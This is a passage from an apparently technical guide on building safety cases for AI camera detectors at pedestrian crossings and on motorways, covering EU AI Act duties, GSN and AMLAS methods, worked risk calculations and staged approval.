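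A member state identifies critical entities using its national risk assessment and three criteria, which the European Commission (2025) sets out in guidelines on that directive. An organisation must provide an essential service, operate and have its infrastructure in that country, and be important enough that an incident would cause significant disruption. Member states had to identify the first entities by 17 July 2026.

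As a result, a camera that controls signals in a capital city could be classed as high-risk while an identical one in a small town is not. A pedestrian missed by either camera faces the same danger. The classification is therefore a poor guide to the safety of a single crossing, though it makes sense if the aim is to prevent large-scale disruption.

A court might reject the Commission's condition that the operator must have been designated. The Act uses the directive's definition of critical infrastructure, which covers assets necessary for an essential service and does not mention this condition. A signal network arguably meets that definition even if no government has listed its operator. The Commission's interpretation is easier to apply, however, because a supplier or authority would otherwise have to judge how essential each road is.

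Designations may be confidential, so a supplier may not know whether its customer is a critical entity. The Commission's solution is for the buyer to require a compliant product without explaining why, which any other road authority can also do.

### Duties and dates

The provider of a high-risk system has to manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. The provider also has to assess whether the system conforms to the Act, apply the CE mark and register the system, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains. Providers of road traffic systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, without an outside body. Organisations that use the system have to follow its instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and monitor how it performs.

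These duties fit a learned model better than a SIL does. The provider must state the system's accuracy, the metrics used to measure it and the circumstances that may reduce it. Training and test data must reflect the places where the provider intends the system to operate. Oversight must account for people's tendency to rely too much on the system's output.

But the Act does not set a required level of accuracy. A provider could truthfully declare a figure as flattering as the 99.99 per cent in the earlier example of ten motorway cameras. An authority still needs to ask for detection rates by condition and type of road user. It also has to show that its own recall settings, signs and staffing make those rates acceptable, because the provider's documents don't cover the junction where the product is used.

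Technical standards might eventually supply more detail. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one of the standards requested for high-risk AI had been published. It covers quality management, or how a provider organises its work, so a company can follow it and still make a camera that performs badly in rain.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, partly because these standards were late. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that this date is fixed, so a further delay to the standards will not automatically postpone it.

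If a high-risk system is on the market or in use before 2 December 2027, the Act generally applies only once the system's design changes significantly. McCann FitzGerald explains that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A city that installs a high-risk signal system in early 2027 therefore has until August 2030 to comply, unless the design changes significantly before then. A private motorway company with a similar system might have no deadline until the design changes significantly.

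It may be unclear whether a software update that retrains a neural network is a significant change. Legal 500 reports that significant changes are assessed for each type and model, so one update could affect the legal position of every site using that model. A contract can require the supplier to say, before each update, whether it considers the change significant and why. The authority should retest the system whatever the supplier's answer.

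### Who enforces the rules

In the EU, national market surveillance authorities will enforce most of the AI Act's high-risk duties. Germany has given the central role to its Federal Network Agency, the Bundesnetzagentur. Providers that breach these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, but each member state decides how far public authorities can be fined. Separate bodies approve tunnels under the tunnel directive, so two regulators could review the same camera system and require different files.

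Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Office of Rail and Road monitors National Highways and can fine it for breaching certain obligations, which is why the radar results are public. Its role does not extend to signals on local roads. Regulations from 2007 apply the European tunnel requirements in Britain, and the Health and Safety at Work Act gives employers a general duty to protect the public as far as is reasonably practicable. Neither sets a detection rate. By contrast, operators of offshore oil installations must get a regulator to accept their safety case before they can operate.

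In the United States, the Federal Highway Administration publishes the national manual for traffic control devices, and states adopt it or their own conforming versions. State and local agencies choose and approve the detectors. The National Transportation Safety Board can investigate a crash and recommend changes, but cannot order them. If someone sues after an injury, a court may examine how the state or local agency tested the detectors.

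No general rule in the EU, Britain or the United States requires a safety case for a camera that controls an ordinary traffic signal. The AI Act's technical file and the tunnel directive's safety documentation contain parts of one, and an authority can make the rest a condition of purchase. British and American buyers may also benefit from the EU's rules, because they can ask a supplier for the declaration of accuracy it has prepared for European customers and the test results behind it.

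## Putting the safety case together: two worked examples

The law seldom requires a safety case for a traffic camera, so the authority has to decide what to put in one. A top claim such as "Adding the camera leaves no pedestrian with less time to cross than before" can be checked, because a single counterexample would disprove it, whereas "The camera is safe" is too vague.

The case then states what the detector may change, by how much, and in what operating conditions. It lists the hazards, such as traffic getting a green light while someone is still in the road, and the requirements that follow from each one. Some requirements apply to the detector and others to the controller, the signs or the staff. The case then gives evidence of whether the system meets each requirement, and ends with a list of the remaining doubts and who has accepted them.

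The hardest step is usually linking the hazard to the detector, because the two are measured in different units. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) discuss an earlier template for self-driving cars. Its sample claims include a limit of 89 crashes per million miles for the car and correct identification of traffic lights in 87 per cent of images for the detector. The template does not show how the second figure affects the first. Salay and colleagues instead write each claim as a probability with an upper limit, then split it arithmetically until a tester can measure every part. This confines the uncertainty of generalising from tests to the lowest-level claims, where a reviewer can find it. The two examples below use a much simpler version of this method.

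### Drawing the argument

Goal structuring notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, presents a safety argument as a diagram. Its current definition is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network. GSN has six main elements.

| Element | Shape | Example for a crossing |
|---|---|---|
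| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The detector misses no more than 1 in 100 slow walkers |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue separately for each type of pedestrian |
| Solution (evidence) | Circle | Results of staged crossings on wet nights |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | Clearance time of 15 seconds, extendable to 20 |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | Nobody moves the camera between inspections |
| Justification | Oval marked J | Why the authority chose 1 in 100 |

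Arrows connect each claim to its support, and they must not form a loop. This rules out circular reasoning, such as arguing that the detector must be reliable because nobody has been hurt, and that nobody will be hurt because the detector is reliable. A small hollow diamond marks a claim that still needs support.

Reviewers should look hardest at the assumptions, which are the ovals marked A. The standard defines an assumption as a deliberately unsubstantiated statement, and each assumption applies to the whole argument beneath it. An author can therefore make a weak case look finished by turning its most difficult claim into an assumption. SCSC warns that using the notation does not make an argument true.

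### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, sets out what a safety case for a neural network should contain, which GSN does not. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each of which produces part of the argument.

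In the first stage, the team decides which of the system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet. Other equipment can reduce how much the component has to do. If the side road has recall, for example, the camera does not have to detect every waiting car. A human check can also reduce it, but the team has to allow for automation bias.

In the second stage, the team turns those requirements into testable ones. Hawkins and colleagues, for example, start with a car that must identify pedestrians at a crossing 50 metres ahead, and derive a limit on the box the software draws around each person. The box may be no more than 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. For a fixed camera, a more useful requirement might be that the software places the person's feet inside the detection zone. The requirements must cover robustness as well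 as performance, so that detection still works when the light or the person's posture changes.

The third stage concerns data, which has to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Pictures taken from cars may not be relevant to a camera on a tall pole. The data can seldom be complete. Hawkins and colleagues, for example, consider 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction, a total of 16,856 combinations. The team therefore has to record which combinations are missing and explain why the gaps are acceptable.

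In the fourth stage, developers train and compare candidate models and record why they chose one. The choice can affect safety, because two models with the same average accuracy may differ in how well they detect cyclists. In the fifth stage, other people try to make the chosen model fail, using data that they collected for this purpose and that the developers have never seen.

The last stage covers installation and use. The team tests the model in the real system, then monitors whether the developers' assumptions still hold. If they assumed daylight, for instance, the system has to detect when it is getting dark. The team also predicts the model's errors and designs the system to tolerate them. For example, if the model stops detecting a pedestrian for only a few frames, the system can ignore the gap because people do not vanish.

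A road authority that buys a finished product cannot carry out the third and fourth stages, but it can ask the supplier for the records. It can do the rest itself, using its own video for the fifth stage. The authority cannot use AMLAS to decide whether a camera should be allowed to shorten a crossing time at all, because the method assumes that the requirements for the whole system are already correct.

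### Published cases mostly concern vehicles

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete AMLAS safety case for software that brakes a car when it detects a pedestrian. The software runs only in a simulator, in deliberately simple conditions, yet AMLAS requires 34 separate items of evidence. The paper reports that simulated training images are especially limited as negative examples, meaning scenes in which the software should detect nobody. A safety case built on simulated images is therefore weak evidence about false detections on a real road.

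Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues (2024) point out in *I came, I saw, I certified* that researchers who propose methods for machine-learning safety cases often do not publish a complete case, which makes the available ones valuable. Other recent examples also concern vehicles. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) works through an assurance argument for object detection in a car, and *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) structures one for automated vehicles in GSN.

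Some work on fixed equipment comes closer to roadside cameras. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) analyses the hazards of automated vehicles in a depot, but defers allocating safety requirements to parts of the system. *Roadside LiDAR for Cooperative Safety Auditing at Urban Intersections* (2026) describes a pilot in New York that tracked road users with laser sensors, not cameras. People checked the near misses it recorded, so the pilot produced evidence about a junction's safety, not a case for letting a detector control its signals.

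An authority can reuse the structure of a vehicle's safety case, but very little of its evidence. A car's camera is low and moving, and the car can brake when it detects someone. A roadside camera views the same place from above all year and can affect people only through signals, signs and staff.

### A crossing that adds time or cuts it

Suppose a crossing has 400 pedestrian phases a day, with one person in each, and the detector misses 1 per cent of people. All the figures in this example are invented.

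In the first design, the clearance time is 15 seconds, which is adequate by the usual standard, and the controller can extend it to 20 when the software detects someone still crossing. If 2 per cent of phases have a slow walker who needs the extra time, eight people a day need it. The detector misses an average of 0.08 of them a day, or one person every 12 or 13 days. That person still gets the 15 seconds they would have had at an ordinary crossing.

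In the second design, the clearance time is 20 seconds, and the controller cuts it to 15 when the crossing appears empty. If 20 per cent of phases still have someone crossing at 15 seconds, that is 80 people a day, of whom an average of 0.8 lose protection, or about 290 a year. On a crossing 60 feet wide, someone who walks at 3 feet per second needs all 20 seconds. If the time ends at 15 seconds, they still have 15 feet to go, which is more than the width of a traffic lane.

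The second design fails ten times as often as the first, and its failures matter more because they remove protective time. If its detector stopped detecting people altogether, 80 people a day would lose protection.

It is better to set the requirement in terms of people who lose protection than in terms of collisions, because the number of collisions depends on how often drivers fail to notice the remaining pedestrian, and no test of the camera can show that. The second design causes a collision about every three and a half years if drivers fail one time in 1,000, and about three a year if they fail one time in 100.

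If the authority allows one such person a year, the detector may miss only 1 in 29,200 of the people still crossing at 15 seconds. By the rule of three, showing this would require about 88,000 such people to be detected without a miss, which would take three years of video from this crossing. Few authorities could justify that to save five seconds, so the practical answer is to use the camera only to add time.

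The safety case also needs to define a "miss" carefully. Suppose the software detects a woman for most of her crossing but loses her for half a second just after the 15-second mark. Most tests would count her as detected, yet the controller could end her crossing time at that moment. The second design should therefore require the software to report an occupied crossing as occupied at every moment when the controller could act. Requiring the crossing to appear empty for two seconds before any cut would prevent errors from brief losses like this one.

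### Whether the detector misses slow walkers more often

Both calculations assume that the detector misses slow walkers no more often than other people. This is doubtful, because some slow walkers use wheelchairs or walking frames, which are rare in training data. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a data set can have equal numbers in each class and still be unbalanced in a way that matters. Their example is a model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6 per cent of the training data came from men.

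Suppose the detector misses 10 per cent of slow walkers. Its average miss rate across all 400 people can still be 1 per cent if it misses about 0.8 per cent of the others. In the first design, it then fails to help 0.8 slow walkers a day instead of 0.08. The extension helps about a tenth fewer slow walkers, but nobody has less time than before.

In the second design, the number of people who lose protection rises from 0.8 a day to about 1.4. More than half of them are slow walkers, who have the farthest left to go. The overall miss rate has not changed, so a test that reported only the average would not reveal the problem.

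Checking the assumption takes fairly little effort. About eight days of video would contain 60 slow walkers. If the detector misses 1 per cent of them, three or more misses would occur only about one time in 45, but at 10 per cent they would occur about 19 times in 20. Three misses are therefore a reasonable trigger for an investigation. Fewer than three would not prove the assumption, because a detector that misses 3 per cent would reach the trigger only about one time in four. Reviewers have to pick out the slow walkers on the video themselves, and testers may have to stage crossings by wheelchair users.

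### From a stopped van to a closed lane

In the second example, a van breaks down and stays for 30 minutes in a motorway lane that carries 1,200 vehicles an hour. The top claim is that camera detection at least halves the number of drivers who approach the van in its lane. Most of these drivers would see the van and steer round it, so the number measures exposure to danger rather than crashes.

Suppose that, without detection, the control room learns of the van after 17 minutes, the average on the stretch of the M25 without radar. The other figures are invented. By the time the operator closes the lane, 340 drivers have approached the van. If 90 per cent of later drivers obey the closure, another 26 ignore it, bringing the total who approach the van to 366.

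The camera system depends on four links:

- The software detects 85 per cent of stopped vehicles.
- Each alert arrives 30 seconds after the vehicle stops.
- Operators close the lane within another 90 seconds for 80 per cent of alerts. For the rest, they close it ten minutes after the vehicle stopped.
- 90 per cent of drivers obey the closure.

When the closure is prompt, 96 drivers approach the van in its lane, compared with 240 when it is slow. If the software misses the van, the number is 366, as before. The average, weighted by how often each case happens, is 161. This is 56 per cent lower than without detection, so the claim holds.

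We can find which link matters most by making each one perfect in turn and calculating how many fewer drivers approach the van. The last column shows the same calculation with 98 per cent of drivers obeying the closure.

| Link made perfect | Reduction if 90% obey | Reduction if 98% obey |
|---|---|---|
| Software detects every vehicle | 36 | 39 |
| Alert arrives immediately | 8 | 8 |
| Operator always closes the lane promptly | 24 | 27 |
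| Every driver obeys | 49 | 10 |

Driver compliance matters most in the first case, and detection in the second. The authority therefore needs to measure compliance, which it can do by counting vehicles in the closed lane on recorded video, before it spends money on a better detector. The detector's delay matters least in both cases, although it is an easy figure for a supplier to advertise.

The claim also has less margin than it seems. With 90 per cent compliance, it would fail if the detection rate alone fell below about 76 per cent, or if the share of alerts that operators respond to promptly alone fell below about 62 per cent. It would also fail if detection fell to 80 per cent and prompt responses to 70 per cent, even though both rates would be above their individual limits. A monthly check should therefore recalculate the whole chain.

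Weather can weaken several links at once. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) recommend in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* that designers not assume failures are independent. If fog cuts both the detection rate and the share of prompt responses to 40 per cent, about 293 drivers approach the van, only a fifth fewer than without detection. The authority then has to exclude fog from the claim and use its fallback in those conditions.

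### Security

All these figures describe a system that nobody has tampered with. Borg and colleagues leave security out of their case because ISO 21448, the standard they follow, does not cover deliberate attacks. Leaving it out is reasonable for a demonstration in a simulator, but a safety case for use on a public road needs evidence that people cannot easily interfere with the camera.

This evidence can form a separate security case with its own claims. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024) explains that an author can divide such a case by the information that needs protection. For a traffic camera, that would include the video, the detection zones, the software and the messages to the controller or control room. The evidence might cover who can change each, how the authority would notice an unauthorised change, and what independent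 security testers found.

Security evidence can go out of date when someone discovers a new weakness in software that has not changed. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend reviewing the security analysis periodically, after updates to safety-related components, and whenever new information about threats appears. Limiting what the detector can do also helps. If the controller allowed a camera only to extend the crossing time, by at most five seconds, someone who took over the camera could delay traffic but could not shorten anyone's crossing time.

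### Approval in stages

Some of the evidence can come only from real use, so approval has to be gradual. Hawkins and colleagues list silent running, described earlier for software updates, as one way to test a new system. They also give the example of a six-month hospital trial in which software advises clinicians, who make the diagnoses and can overrule it. An authority can use both approaches before it lets a detector control anything.

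| Stage | Crossing that adds time | Stopped-vehicle alert | Evidence needed to begin | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Software only records when it would add time | Software only records its alerts | Checked camera view and zones, good results on unseen video | New equipment disturbs the existing system |
| Advisory use | Engineers review proposed extensions afterwards | Operators check every alert | Miss rates for each condition and type of road user | Too many alerts to check, or missed incidents take longer to find |
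| Limited control | Up to 5 extra seconds on dry days | Alert sets a warning sign | Advisory results in those conditions, tested fallback | Extensions run past their limit, or signs warn the wrong carriageway |
| Full control | Extra time in all tested conditions | Alert closes the lane | Results for every added condition, and proof that alerts identify the correct lane | A missed group of pedestrians, or one wrong lane closed |

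Advisory use is less informative at the crossing, because nobody can act on advice within five seconds. It mainly lets engineers see what the controller would have done. Limited control then provides evidence that the earlier stages cannot, such as whether regular users start to cross later because they expect extra time. If they do, a missed detection could leave them in more danger than before the camera was installed, and the argument that adding time is harmless would no longer hold.

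The motorway system never has to go beyond advisory use, because the claim in the second example is based on an operator closing the lane. Automatic closure would need a new safety case with much stronger evidence. For each stage, the authority should name the person who can stop that stage and the fallback that takes over. After a software update, the system returns to silent running until it passes the tests again.

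### Objections to safety cases

Charles Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft, observed that safety cases tend to give the answer the customer or designer wants. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) quotes this criticism and accepts that the charge of bias may be justified. The bias arises partly because standard definitions call for a compelling argument that the system is safe, so people writing safety cases look for supporting evidence and pay less attention to evidence that the system is unsafe.

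The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has proposed that certification should instead try to show that the system is unsafe. SCSC replies that looking only for evidence of this could create the opposite bias, and suggests a case that covers both safe and unsafe characteristics. It adds that a case can succeed without proving its top claim, because it is useful to learn that a system is not yet safe enough. For example, the case for a crossing would succeed if it showed that the camera should not operate on wet nights.

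A supplier can also choose which evidence to submit, for example by running six tests and reporting only the best four. The authority can prevent this by agreeing the list of tests in advance and requiring every result. It should also pay someone outside the project to look for failures, and require the safety case to include the results whatever they show. At the crossing, that person might walk across at dusk in a dark coat, or lie down on the crossing while the road is closed.

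The 2021 edition of GSN lets reviewers record such challenges. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) refers to Haddon-Cave's criticism when it introduces the new symbols. A reviewer can attach a challenge to any claim, item of evidence or link, and put a cross over one that the challenge defeats. The defeated claim stays visible, so the next reader can see what went wrong.

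Calculations can make a case look firmer than it is. The figure of 161 drivers in the second example depends partly on an invented compliance rate. If only 80 per cent of drivers obeyed the closure, detection would reduce the number who approach the van by about 46 per cent, and the claim would fail. The authority needs to show the range of plausible results and identify any assumption that could change the decision. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) found that an earlier published case for automated parking had no numerical method for judging how far to trust its claims.

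A simple register of doubts is a good start. An entry on driver compliance could record that nobody has measured it, that an engineer will count vehicles at the next ten closures, and that the authority will not rely on the claim until then. Sivakumar and colleagues found that researchers use several overlapping terms for such gaps and have no consistent way to classify them, so people may overlook some kinds. Plain descriptions avoid part of that problem, provided someone must resolve each entry by a set date.

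Independent review supports all of these measures only if the reviewer can examine evidence outside the file. A reviewer who receives only the supplier's summary can check the reasoning but cannot discover a missing test. The contract should therefore give the reviewer access to the raw video and fault logs, and the reviewer's payment should not depend on approval.

A weak link in the argument is also easy to miss in a long safety case. Sivakumar and colleagues mention a preliminary safety case for airport surveillance that ran to 200 pages. A camera that only extends green lights on a slow road may need just a few pages, which leaves reviewers more time for cameras whose errors can put someone in front of moving traffic.
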